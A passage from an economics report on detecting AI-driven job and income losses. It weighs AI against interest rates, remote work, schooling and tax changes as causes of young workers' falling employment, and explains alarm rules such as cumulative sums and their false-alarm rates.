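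In cities with a cap on taxis, the losses were smaller or absent. In New York, where medallion prices halved, drivers' earnings were slightly higher than they would otherwise have been. But Blint-Welsh, in *Yellow taxis are declining, but it’s complicated*, cites city figures showing that peak-hour net revenue per yellow cab driver fell by 25 percent in two years. Both findings can be true, because a driver who switched from a yellow cab to Uber stayed in the tax study but not in the yellow cab figures.

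The medallion price was a poor guide to drivers' income because it measured the owner's investment, and many drivers leased their cabs and owned no medallion. The fall in price did cause lasting losses for owners who had borrowed to buy a medallion. Washington Square News' *Trouble for taxis in a struggling industry* (2025) put its value at $90,000 to about $200,000, down from as much as $1.3 million in 2013.

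Court reporters and tax preparers cannot sell their licences, so there is no licence price that could fall as AI threatens their income. Creators can sell their copyrights, and a buyer of songs would estimate future royalties much as a buyer of a taxi licence estimates future fares, but the sale price is often private.

### Copyright registrations

US copyright protects a work from the moment someone creates it. Registration is optional, but it lets creators seek larger remedies in court. If AI made works easier to produce, one might expect registrations to rise while human creators' incomes fell. Registrations have instead fallen 14 percent, from 484,589 in fiscal 2022 to 415,780 in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report FY 2025*.

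AI works have not swelled the count partly because the Office registers only human authorship. Applicants must disclaim any substantial AI-generated part, and the Office refuses works made by a machine alone. In *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, Perlmutter (2026) told the Senate in May that the Office had registered more than 7,000 claims with such disclaimers, roughly half a percent of all registrations since it issued its guidance in March 2023. Some applicants probably do not mention their use of AI, so the true share may be higher. Still, Deezer receives more AI tracks in five days than the Copyright Office registers claims of all kinds in a year.

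The fall in registrations is not good evidence of displacement either, because the yearly total depends on how fast the Copyright Office processes claims. The total dropped by 56 percent in fiscal 2008, when a new processing system created a backlog, and by 2010 it was higher than before the drop. The number of claims received, 510,003 in fiscal 2025, does not depend on processing speed and is available about two months sooner.

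One registration can also cover many works. A rule due to take effect in fiscal 2026 lets an artist register up to 20 published artworks together. If the illustrator used to register 20 drawings a year separately and now files one group application, her count falls by 95 percent although she has drawn just as much. Bernstein Shur's *Inside the Copyright Office* reports that the Office also proposed a fee increase in 2026, which may deter registration by people who earn little from each work.

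People who register copyrights are not typical creators. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026), a study by the Copyright Office's economists found that many registrations come from areas where people are older, more educated and better paid. A young freelancer who sells cheap illustrations online may never register anything.

Databases of licensed works, such as a stock site's catalogue or a collecting society's list of songs, are closer to the market and often admit AI-assisted work. The number of works in them can rise while dilution reduces what human creators earn, so catalogue size is a poor guide to income, as with Deezer's uploads. The number of people whose works earned anything in a given year would be more informative.

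### Matching licences to incomes

A licence register is probably more useful as a list of people than as a count. It identifies an occupation that tax returns leave vague, so by matching the two, a researcher could follow the total income of every licensed court reporter, including freelancers who work at depositions. The English exam figures suggest that more people tried to enter the occupation in 2025 than in 2024, but they don't show whether people already in it lost income.

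The IRS could go further with tax preparers, since it already has the register and the returns they prepare. If a preparer normally files 200 returns by the end of March and this year files 150, the IRS could see the drop within weeks, long before she gave up her registration. It would still need to check whether her clients had turned to AI, a cheaper preparer or ordinary tax software.

This approach would cover only a small part of the workforce that AI might affect. Chandar's seven most exposed occupations also include programmers, web developers, proofreaders and writers, who generally need no licence. An illustrator or a copywriter can start or stop work without telling any licensing board.

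## Separating AI from other causes

Payroll files, benefit claims and payout statements contain dates and amounts but not the reasons income changed. If a marketing agency hires no junior staff for a year, its payroll looks the same whether ChatGPT now writes the copy, the bank has raised the interest on the agency's loan, or the owner thinks trainees learn too little when everyone works from home. Researchers have to infer the cause from when the losses began, which occupations and ages they affected, and whether they stopped when the suspected cause did.

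This is hard because the possible causes arrived so close together:

| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Remote work spreads, technology companies hire heavily and schools close |
| Tax year 2022 | US companies can no longer deduct software development costs at once |
| March 2022 | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, starts raising interest rates |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
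| March 2023 | OpenAI lets other companies build the ChatGPT model into their software |
| Summer 2023 | The Federal Reserve stops raising rates |
| August 2023 | OpenAI releases a version of ChatGPT for large companies |

The Stanford payroll study tests several of these explanations on the same workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in each occupation between November 2022 and June 2026, and compared the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. They then repeated the comparison with *controls*, which in effect compare exposed and unexposed occupations that are alike in some other respect, such as how many of their workers have a degree. These estimates come from firms with records since January 2018:

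| Control | Gap for the most exposed young workers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.18 | 0.04 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.18 | 0.04 |
| Remote work offered in job ads | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Share of college graduates | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| All three | −0.08 | 0.06 |

A gap of −0.18 means employment grew 18 percentage points less in the exposed occupations. With all three controls, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, which is compatible both with no effect of AI and with an effect as large as the original gap.

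### Higher interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Companies that borrow to expand hire fewer people when borrowing costs more. If higher rates caused the losses, demand for workers exposed to AI should have started to fall in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the decline should have eased once rates stopped rising.

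The first prediction holds. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) analyzed 238 million US job ads collected by Lightcast. Ads for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Employment would fall later, as people left and employers did not replace them. The economists also doubt that companies could have replaced staff with AI so quickly. Nearly half of the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before the business version of ChatGPT existed. Even at the end of that year, fewer than 10 percent of large firms told the Census Bureau they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

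They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a loss that affects only the young. An occupation might have 1,000 workers of each age from 22 to 65. If employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year and the 65-year-olds retire, everyone else is a year older and there are no 22-year-olds. The 22-to-25 age group shrinks from 4,000 people to 3,000, or by 25 percent, while every older group stays the same size. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) makes a related point about the present "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which people who need a first job feel the slowdown before people who already have one.

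Aging can explain why young workers did worse in exposed occupations than in others only if hiring also slowed more in the exposed ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet think it did, because of interest rates. They consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to capital costs, and these sectors employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations but less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

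Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied with estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates. By this measure, AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive than others, which is why controlling for rate sensitivity leaves the gap at −0.18. Construction, for example, reacts strongly to rates and has little AI exposure. But the measure fits 2022 poorly because it comes from rate changes before 2020, mainly reflects goods-producing industries and does not distinguish workers by age. A software start-up that relied on cheap investment money might have reacted much more strongly than the measure implies.

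The continued decline is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation. The gap between exposed and unexposed young workers was still widening in June 2026, after rates had stabilized and then fallen. *You're (not) Hired* used the wage reports that employers file with the states and found that exposed industries were not especially sensitive to unexpected rate changes, and that such changes do not explain the sudden drop in hiring after ChatGPT's release.

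Frank and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion using unemployment claims. When their statistical model lets the effect of AI exposure on unemployment risk vary with the interest rate, the period after ChatGPT's release explains less than 0.1 percent of the variation. When the model leaves out the interest rate, the post-ChatGPT effect is large and highly significant.

Exposed workers' unemployment risk was already rising from March to November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so something other than ChatGPT must have caused that early rise. This is a reason not to treat November 2022 as the start of AI's effect, but it is weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. The interest rate is the same across the whole country each month, and it rose through 2022 and 2023 and then stayed high for some time. It therefore moves much like a variable that switches on at ChatGPT's release,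 and the two differ mainly in those eight months.

Sweden's central bank started raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. ProMarket describes a study of all the ads on the Swedish public employment service's job site, which checked whether the decline in ads began between those two events and found little evidence that ChatGPT was responsible. But ads do not record the age of the person hired, so this result could be consistent with the decline among young Swedes in the payroll register.

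### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Technology companies and other office employers hired heavily during the pandemic. If they were only reversing that hiring, employment in AI-exposed jobs relative to other jobs should have fallen back to its pre-pandemic level and then stopped falling.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using the panel that starts in 2018. The table shows young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018–19:

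| Date | Relative position (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 0 |
| Mid-2020 | +13 |
| November 2022 | About 0 |
| June 2026 | −17 |

The relative position of exposed occupations rose by 13 points during the pandemic and then fell by 30, ending 17 points below its old baseline. If the fall had only been a correction of the pandemic gain, it should have ended in late 2022. Instead, the decline went on for more than three years, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues see as a reason to look for a lasting change that affects young workers in particular. They name AI, disrupted schooling and remote work as possible causes.

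The pre-trend still makes it hard to date the loss to ChatGPT's release, because the decline did not speed up afterward. Between mid-2020 and November 2022, the relative position fell by about 13 points in 29 months, or 0.45 points a month. From then until June 2026 it fell by 17 points in 43 months, or 0.4 points a month. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line from November 2022 gives a position of about −19, slightly worse than what happened. So the 17 points count as a new loss only if the earlier decline would otherwise have stopped at the old baseline. That is plausible, since part of the 2020 peak probably came from lockdown layoffs in less exposed jobs, which later came back, but the data cannot confirm it.

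Frank and colleagues also found a shortfall that began before ChatGPT's release, in this case among graduates. They used the LinkedIn profiles of about 10.6 million people to compare each graduating class with the classes of 2013 to 2020 at the same number of months after graduation. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had, with no such shortfall in the least exposed jobs. However, recent graduates also did worse at getting well-paid jobs in general, and that pattern was, if anything, clearer than the one for AI exposure.

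Dropping computer occupations from the payroll comparison leaves the estimated gap for young workers essentially unchanged, and dropping technology companies makes it only slightly smaller. A correction limited to technology therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

### Remote work and outsourcing

Beginners are harder to supervise and train when their manager rarely meets them. If this has made employers less willing to hire beginners, the losses should appear among beginners in occupations that people can do from home, but not among experienced workers.

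AI would probably produce much the same pattern. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by the share of their job ads that offered remote or hybrid work in 2021–22. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

Lambert and Schindler then measured the share of new hires that went to juniors, using 243 million hires from online résumés in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The table shows how much this share fell from 2023 on for each standard deviation of exposure, in percentage points:

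| | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI exposure | −1.34 | −0.41 |

Remote work and AI exposure each seem to explain the decline when tested alone. When they are tested together, remote work keeps most of its effect and AI exposure loses about two-thirds of its effect. The result was similar when Lambert and Schindler compared groups of jobs within firms, and it held in 15 of 16 combinations of country and method. The exception was one of the British tests on new hires, where both effects remained.

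Firms that offered remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22 later cut juniors' share of hires and of job ads by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points, compared with firms whose mix of occupations was equally suited to remote work and AI. This is stronger evidence than the exposure scores because it is based on what the firms did.

When two related causes are included in the same model, the model tends to attribute the effect to the one that is measured better. The remote-work score is based on what employers offered, while the AI score is a judgment of what AI could do. In simulations where AI was the true cause but its score contained as much random noise as signal, Lambert and Schindler's method wrongly attributed the effect to remote work only 4.8 percent of the time. This result does not address the possibility that the AI score identifies the wrong employers, since two firms with the same occupations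 get the same score even if only one of them uses AI.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), published on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, estimates that remote work explains 64 percent of the recent rise in unemployment among young college graduates. The estimate is based on a comparison of occupations, reported in Fortune (2026). In occupations that people can do remotely, unemployment among young graduates rose by about 1 percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while it fell slightly among graduates aged 29 and over. In other occupations there was little difference between the two age groups.

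In the payroll data, by contrast, controlling for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work reduces the gap only from −0.18 to −0.15. Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that are difficult to do from home, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in juniors' share of hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and infer seniority from job titles and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records and workers' ages. Online profiles overrepresent white-collar workers and ADP's records overrepresent large firms, so neither clearly represents the country better.

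Outsourcing is a related explanation, since an employer who can manage a bookkeeper working from home can also hire one abroad. Outsourcing should reduce incomes only in jobs that can be done remotely. The losses among tellers and receptionists are therefore evidence against it being the only cause, though it could still explain some of the losses among programmers.

Remote work may also lead firms to adopt AI. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms which took up remote work in 2021–22 were later more likely to adopt generative AI. This might only mean that some firms adopt new technology more readily. To check, the paper tested whether its estimate of remote work in 2021–22 also predicted the same firms' demand for AI skills and advanced degrees in 2017–19, and it did not. If remote work does lead firms to adopt AI, controlling for remote work also removes some of AI's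 effect.

### Weaker schooling

School and college closures during the pandemic may have left young people less prepared for office work. If so, employers would hire fewer of them for jobs that need a degree, whether or not AI can do those jobs. Young people in other jobs would be unaffected.

Education makes more difference than any other control in the payroll study. Adding each occupation's share of college graduates halves the gap from −0.18 to −0.09, and the remaining gap is significant only at the 10 percent level. In the panel of firms that starts in 2021, the same control shrinks the gap from −0.19 to −0.06, and it is no longer significant.

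The better estimate depends on what the share of graduates measures. If employers are hiring fewer young financial analysts because recent graduates are less prepared, education is a *confounder*, a separate cause that happens to be common in exposed occupations, and −0.09 is the better estimate of AI's effect. If they are hiring fewer because AI can now do what analysts learn from textbooks, the share of graduates partly measures how much AI can replace, and education is the *channel* through which AI reduces hiring. Controlling for education would then remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure, and −0.18 would be closer to the truth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

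More data of the same kind would not narrow the range much, because there is no large group of graduate jobs with little exposure to AI. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35 percent graduates. The model therefore estimates how graduate jobs with little exposure would have fared from occupations in between.

The evidence is mixed when occupations are split by education. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and AI exposure made little difference, which is consistent with a general problem in graduate hiring. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed ones. This gap extended to workers up to age 30, and poor preparation for graduate jobs would not explain it.

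The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that employment rates have grown more slowly for young adults at every level of education than for other workers. Neither AI nor weaker college teaching would obviously hold back all of these groups, so part of the gap probably has a broader cause.

Frank and colleagues analyzed 3 million course syllabi. Graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks that language models can do had slightly shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release. If AI had made textbook knowledge worthless to employers, these graduates' searches should have become longer. But the association is very small, and the newest syllabi date from 2017, so this is weak evidence that AI has not hurt graduates by devaluing their education.

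### The tax rule for software development

From tax year 2022, Section 174 of the US tax code required companies to deduct the cost of domestic research, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of immediately. Suppose a software company earns $1 million and spends all of it on developers. Under the old rule it would have no taxable profit, but under the new one it can deduct at most a fifth of the salaries in the first year, leaving at least $800,000 in taxable profit. At the federal rate of 21 percent, it would owe at least $168,000.

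A tax rule like this should reduce employment of developers, both experienced and beginner, mostly at technology companies, but it gives a company no reason to hire fewer receptionists. The gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations or technology companies, so the rule cannot explain the overall pattern. It may still explain some of the fall in employment among developers, who are often cited as the main example of AI's effect. Frank and colleagues list the rule among the possible causes but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs.

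### Cuts that companies blame on AI

Chief executives who hired too many people may tell investors that AI has made staff unnecessary rather than admit the mistake. Brookings therefore advises caution about research that relies on companies' own statements. If this practice, known as *AI washing*, is common, layoffs attributed to AI should rise without a matching rise in job losses at companies that use AI heavily.

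The evidence loosely fits that prediction. Frank and colleagues note that companies name AI in a growing share of announced job cuts, while most studies of actual adoption find little or no effect on earnings, hours or vacancies. In the payroll data, young workers in jobs exposed to AI were no more likely than others to leave or lose them.

Payroll counts do not depend on what companies say, so AI washing cannot distort them directly. It can distort any test that identifies layoffs by their announcements, as the California researchers did with six employers. A count of announcements would also miss the jobs lost when a company quietly stops recruiting juniors because of AI, which is the kind of loss that the payroll data show most clearly.

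### What each research design can establish

Some studies divide the damage among several causes. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* estimates that AI's effect on demand for workers caused nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment in the bank's district, which covers all or part of seven states. The New York Fed's 64 percent for remote work is for young graduates nationwide, so the two shares don't have to add up to 100 percent. These calculations can only attribute unemployment to causes the researchers included.

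Comparing workers by their exposure to AI shows whether the more exposed did worse than others, but not why. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that exposure scores also leave out the costs and laws that determine whether employers use AI.

Adding older workers to the comparison removes the effects of some other causes. A *triple difference* subtracts the gap between exposed and other older workers from the same gap among young workers. If a tax rule hurts a software company's staff of all ages equally, its effect cancels out. The effects of remote work and poor schooling remain, because they mainly hurt beginners.

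**Placebo tests** repeat the analysis where AI cannot have had an effect. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calculated the triple difference from wage reports for the recent period and for earlier recessions. Young workers in exposed industries recently lost about 16 percent relative to the comparison groups, while the results for earlier recessions ranged from a loss of 8 percent to a gain of 9 percent. The recent loss is unusually large, even for a bad labor market.

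The study also shuffled the AI exposure scores among industries at random 999 times, and only one shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one. But about 12 percent of shuffles produced a gap that large when scores could move only within broad sectors, so that a software publisher could swap scores with a newspaper but not with a restaurant. Much of the apparent effect of AI could therefore be a difference between sectors, which also differ in how they borrow, hire and work. The study's findings on the mechanism also differ from those of other work on wage reports and payrolls. New hires account for only about a quarter of the gap, and shuffled scores often produced a contribution from new hires that large.

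Placebo results also depend on whether the test uses job ads or payroll records. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job ads for exposed occupations fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. In the payroll study, hiring fell less in exposed occupations than in others during the pandemic. Job ads and hiring can differ, and AI may have widened the difference since then by making it easy to post jobs that nobody intends to fill.

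**Release dates** can rule out an AI product as the cause of losses that began before anyone had or expected it. They work best when customers can use new tools immediately and the tools reach different groups at different times, as happened in 2022 with freelance illustrators and then writers.

Before-and-after comparisons work less well for employees. Frank and colleagues argue that no single date separates a world without AI from a world with it. The length of task that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months on average since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. Employers may also stop hiring before they have bought any AI, because of what they expect it to do. A gradual decline from 2023 to 2026 would fit a slow spread of AI, but a slow change in remote work would look similar.

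**Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not** tests the cause more directly. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarizes the Danish survey evidence as showing that workplaces adopting AI reorganized tasks and created AI-related roles, but that AI was not the main reason early-career employment fell. In the United States, however, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found that junior employment fell starting in 2023 at firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into the firms' work.

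Brynjolfsson and colleagues list four problems with this design:

- Firms choose to adopt AI, so a firm that is already cutting costs may both buy AI and stop hiring.
- Adoption is hard to measure, because staff use chatbots that their employer never bought.
- A firm may cut hiring in anticipation, before it counts as an adopter.
- Adopters can affect non-adopters. If an agency with AI cuts its prices and takes a rival's clients, the rival lays off its copywriters. The comparison would then show AI protecting jobs, when it had destroyed them at the other firm.

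**Linking AI spending to labor spending** improves on a yes-or-no measure of adoption by using dated amounts. The Ramp studies use such records, which can show whether a company bought AI, how much it spent, and whether it spent less on freelancers or more on staff in the following months. A drop in freelance invoices one month after a company's first AI payment is much more direct evidence that AI replaced the work than a drop in an occupation exposed to AI.

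A company that stops paying freelancers after buying AI might have cut them anyway, and comparing early with late buyers of AI only partly solves this problem. Company payment records also omit free chatbots and subscriptions that managers pay for personally, such as a $20 plan. To learn whether the freelancers found other clients, researchers would need to match companies' AI invoices with their payrolls and with the later income of the people they stopped paying.

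## Calculating a warning and its rate of false alarms

Payouts to freelancers, payrolls and benefit claims vary from month to month, whether or not AI is taking anyone's work. An early warning system therefore needs a rule for which changes trigger a warning. Any rule will sometimes miss a real loss and sometimes raise a *false alarm*, a warning when no displacement has occurred. Analysts can estimate how often each will happen before they collect any new data.

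### From payouts to an alarm

Suppose a freelance marketplace wants to know when AI starts to reduce copywriters' income. It adds up its monthly payouts to them, but it also needs a comparison series to show what would have happened without AI. Payouts to event photographers might work, since AI can't photograph a wedding but fee changes and tight budgets affect both groups.

| Payouts | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
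|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriters | $2,000,000 | $1,860,000 | −7% |
| Event photographers | $1,000,000 | $1,020,000 | +2% |
| Gap | | | −9 points |

Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes any pattern that repeats every year, such as the summer peaks in California's unemployment claims. But it also makes a permanent loss look temporary. If copywriters' payouts dropped by 20 percent in March 2026 and never recovered, the year-on-year figure would be −20 percent through February 2027 and zero from March 2027.

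Hyman and colleagues, who built California's claims tracker, avoid this in some of their charts by setting November 2022 to 100 and measuring other months against it. But this makes every figure depend on one month. If claims were 10 percent below normal that November, every later figure would be 11 percent too high. An average over a year or two is a safer base, once the analyst has removed the seasonal pattern.

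The threshold depends on how much the gap moves when nothing is wrong. Suppose that from 2015 to 2019 it averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If its movements follow a normal distribution, it will be below −6.6 points (1.645 standard deviations) in 5 percent of ordinary months. The October gap of −9 is below that threshold. Payment data probably have more extreme months than a normal distribution would produce, for instance when one large client leaves. We can check this by counting how many of those 60 months were below −6.6, which should be about three if the 5 percent rate is right.

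A narrow group usually needs a wider threshold. When Hyman and colleagues narrowed their high-exposure group from the top 25 percent of claims to as little as the top 1 percent, the spikes grew.

The analyst must also decide how long a fall in income has to last to trigger a warning. The best-known alarm of this type, the Sahm rule, is triggered when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. Claudia Sahm proposed it in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* as a signal for the government to send people money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), the rise reached half a point within the first four months of all nine recessions since 1960, but also in November 1976, when there was no recession.

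In July 2024 the rise reached 0.53 points, and again no recession followed. Sahm had already told Fortune (2024) that her rule was probably overstating the weakness, because immigration and the pandemic had changed the supply of workers. People who enter the labor force and look for a job count as unemployed even though they have lost no income. The Congressional Research Service attributes about a third of the previous year's rise in unemployment to people entering or re-entering the labor force. If the same share applies to the 0.53 points, job losers would account for only about 0.35. The Sahm rule has no comparison series to correct for this.

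### Adding up small shortfalls

A threshold for single months works badly when a loss is small but persistent. Factories have the same problem with machines that drift slowly out of adjustment, and engineers solve it with a *cumulative sum*:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is how far the gap is below normal in month $t$, in standard deviations. The constant $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the alarm goes off when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, recommends setting $k$ to half the shift one wants to detect, and uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ for a shift of one standard deviation.

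This is how the sum might grow for the copywriters:

| Month | Gap (points) | $z_t$ | $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −5.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −3.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | −6.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 5 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 6 | −5.2 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 7 | −6.4 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 8 | −2.8 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| 9 | −4.8 | 1.2 | 5.1 |

No single month falls below −6.6, but the sum passes 5 in month 9. The sum was last at zero in month 1, which suggests that the loss began around month 2. The average gap since then, about 4.6 points, is an estimate of the size of the loss.

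The chapter compares this method with an alarm for any single month more than three standard deviations from normal. These are the average numbers of periods before each one goes off:

| True shift (standard deviations) | Single-month alarm | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum finds small shifts much sooner, and the single-month alarm is slightly faster for large ones, so engineers often run both. Adding more rules, such as an alarm after seven months in a row on the same side of normal, speeds up detection but causes many more false alarms.

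One false alarm in 465 months is one in almost 39 years for a single occupation, but someone who monitors 100 occupations should expect about 2.6 a year, roughly half of them for rises rather than falls. Even with a cumulative sum, detecting a loss of half a standard deviation takes more than three years on average.

Starting the sum at 2.5 instead of zero shortens the average wait for a warning from 10.4 periods to 6.35 when the shift is one standard deviation. It also makes false alarms slightly more frequent, with one every 430 periods on average instead of every 465. An analyst could restart the sum at 2.5 whenever a much better image generator or language model comes out.

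### More false alarms than true ones

Suppose AI is reducing work in 5 of 100 occupations. A test catches 80 percent of real losses and wrongly reports a loss in 5 percent of unaffected occupations. On average, it will correctly flag 4 of the 5 affected occupations and wrongly flag 4.75 of the other 95, so more than half of its alarms will be false.

A larger share of alarms are false when displacement is rare. If AI affected only one of the 100 occupations, the test would raise an average of 0.8 true alarms and almost 5 false ones. If it affected 20, there would be 16 true alarms and 4 false ones. A warning is therefore least reliable early on, when it would be most useful.

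There are several ways to reduce the false alarms:

| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 5% error rate | 4.0 | 4.75 | 46% |
| One month, 1% error rate | 2.8 | 0.95 | 75% |
| Two independent months in a row | 3.2 | 0.24 | 93% |
| Average of two independent months | 3.8 | 0.24 | 94% |

If a warning requires the test to flag an occupation two months in a row, the probability of catching a real loss is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, and the probability of wrongly flagging an unaffected occupation is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. This removes nearly all the false alarms but delays the warning by a month and misses more real losses. Averaging the two months, with a threshold set to give the same 0.25 percent error rate, catches more real losses because a large drop in one month can offset a small drop in the other.

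Both two-month rules assume that errors in consecutive months are independent. This is often untrue of payment records. If a marketplace raises its fee in May, for example, payouts are lower in both May and June. Suppose 90 percent of the first month's true alarms and half of its false ones recur in the second month. Requiring an alarm in both months then leaves 3.6 true alarms and 2.4 false ones, so only 60 percent are true. If every false alarm recurred, requiring a second month would not make the warning more reliable.

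The way analysts calculate a series can also create this correlation. Each of Hyman and colleagues' three-month averages shares two months of data with the one before it and two with the one after. Year-on-year changes in headcount overlap even more, because each monthly reading shares 11 of its 12 months of hiring and departures with the next. The payroll dashboard shows 34 of these readings in a row with falling headcount among young workers in exposed jobs, but they are not 34 independent confirmations, and together they cover less than four years of hiring.

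Waiting also doesn't help when the loss is real but AI did not cause it. A fall in copywriters' payouts caused by high interest rates could last two years and pass any test of persistence.

### Testing on figures that nobody had at the time

Testing an alarm rule on past data usually makes the rule look better than it is, because statistical agencies have revised the data since they first published it.

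For example, BLS spreads its annual correction to the monthly count of US jobs fairly evenly over the year's estimates (Berger, 2026, *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*). The correction for the year to March 2025 was −898,000 jobs, or about 75,000 a month (Baker, 2026, *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*). A month that BLS first announced as a gain of 60,000 would now appear as a loss of 15,000. A rule that warns of falling employment would go off for that month in a test on today's figures, but it would not have gone off when the first figure was published.

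The correction for the year to March 2024 was −598,000, while the preliminary correction for the year to March 2026 is −79,000. Analysts therefore cannot just subtract the usual error from the latest figures.

Economists have argued about this problem with the US Index of Leading Economic Indicators, which combines series such as benefit claims and stock prices. *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (McGuckin and Ozyildirim, 2003) describes a 1991 study by Diebold and Rudebusch, which found that the index predicted industrial production in its revised form but not with the figures available at the time. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that the index's makers had chosen components that fitted the past.

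McGuckin and Ozyildirim found that the index improved real-time forecasts of growth in a broader measure of the economy, even allowing for changes in its components. They work for the Conference Board, which publishes the index. They say its makers changed components mainly because better data became available, but they concede that the 1996 list removed two false signals from the historical record. Components can always be chosen to remove past errors, so this is little evidence that the new list will avoid future ones.

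AI indicators have similar problems. In the payroll study, young workers' employment in exposed jobs appears to fall more when researchers fill gaps with later occupation codes, which they would not have had at the time. Hyman and colleagues' main observed exposure scores come from conversations with Claude in December 2024 and January 2025, so testing them on claims from 2023 uses information about which jobs AI would reach that nobody had in 2023. A fair test needs a saved copy of every monthly release and exposure scores that already existed on each date.

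### What a finding of no effect rules out

A test can also miss a loss because the data are too imprecise. Its *statistical power* is the probability that it detects a loss of a given size if there is one. The test in the example of 100 occupations had a power of 80 percent. Studies of AI and employment that find no significant effect may have much less power.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large a loss could go undetected in studies that find no clear effect. One such study, by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, used the household survey and found no clear relative fall in employment in occupations exposed to AI.

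Meng and Chen start with surveys of how people use AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, Americans with jobs used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working time and reported that it saved 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. For the dates that match the Budget Lab comparison, each hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours.

Meng and Chen use *full conversion* to mean that employers turn all of that saving into lower employment. Under full conversion, an occupation that did 10 percent of its work with AI would lose about 3.6 percent of its jobs. Nationally, the saved time would equal roughly 2 to 3 million jobs out of 150 million.

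Meng and Chen then re-estimated the Budget Lab comparison. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1.3 percent more in the exposed occupations than in the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5.0 to +7.6 percent. The largest relative loss that fits the data is therefore 5 percent. Their assumptions imply that the exposed group did about 12.8 percentage points more of its work with AI than the comparison group, so the largest loss per point of AI use is

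$$\frac{5.0}{12.8} \approx 0.39$$

percent of employment. Full conversion would mean a loss of 0.36, which is below this upper bound, so the survey does not exclude it.

Full conversion would have lowered exposed employment by about 4.6 percent relative to the comparison group. With an interval this wide, a loss of that size would be statistically significant in the survey only about 30 percent of the time.

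None of this is evidence that AI did destroy those jobs. The best single estimate is still that exposed occupations grew slightly faster. The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- An hour of AI use has the same proportional effect on employment in every occupation. If AI reduces copywriting jobs and creates programming jobs, a single average hides both.
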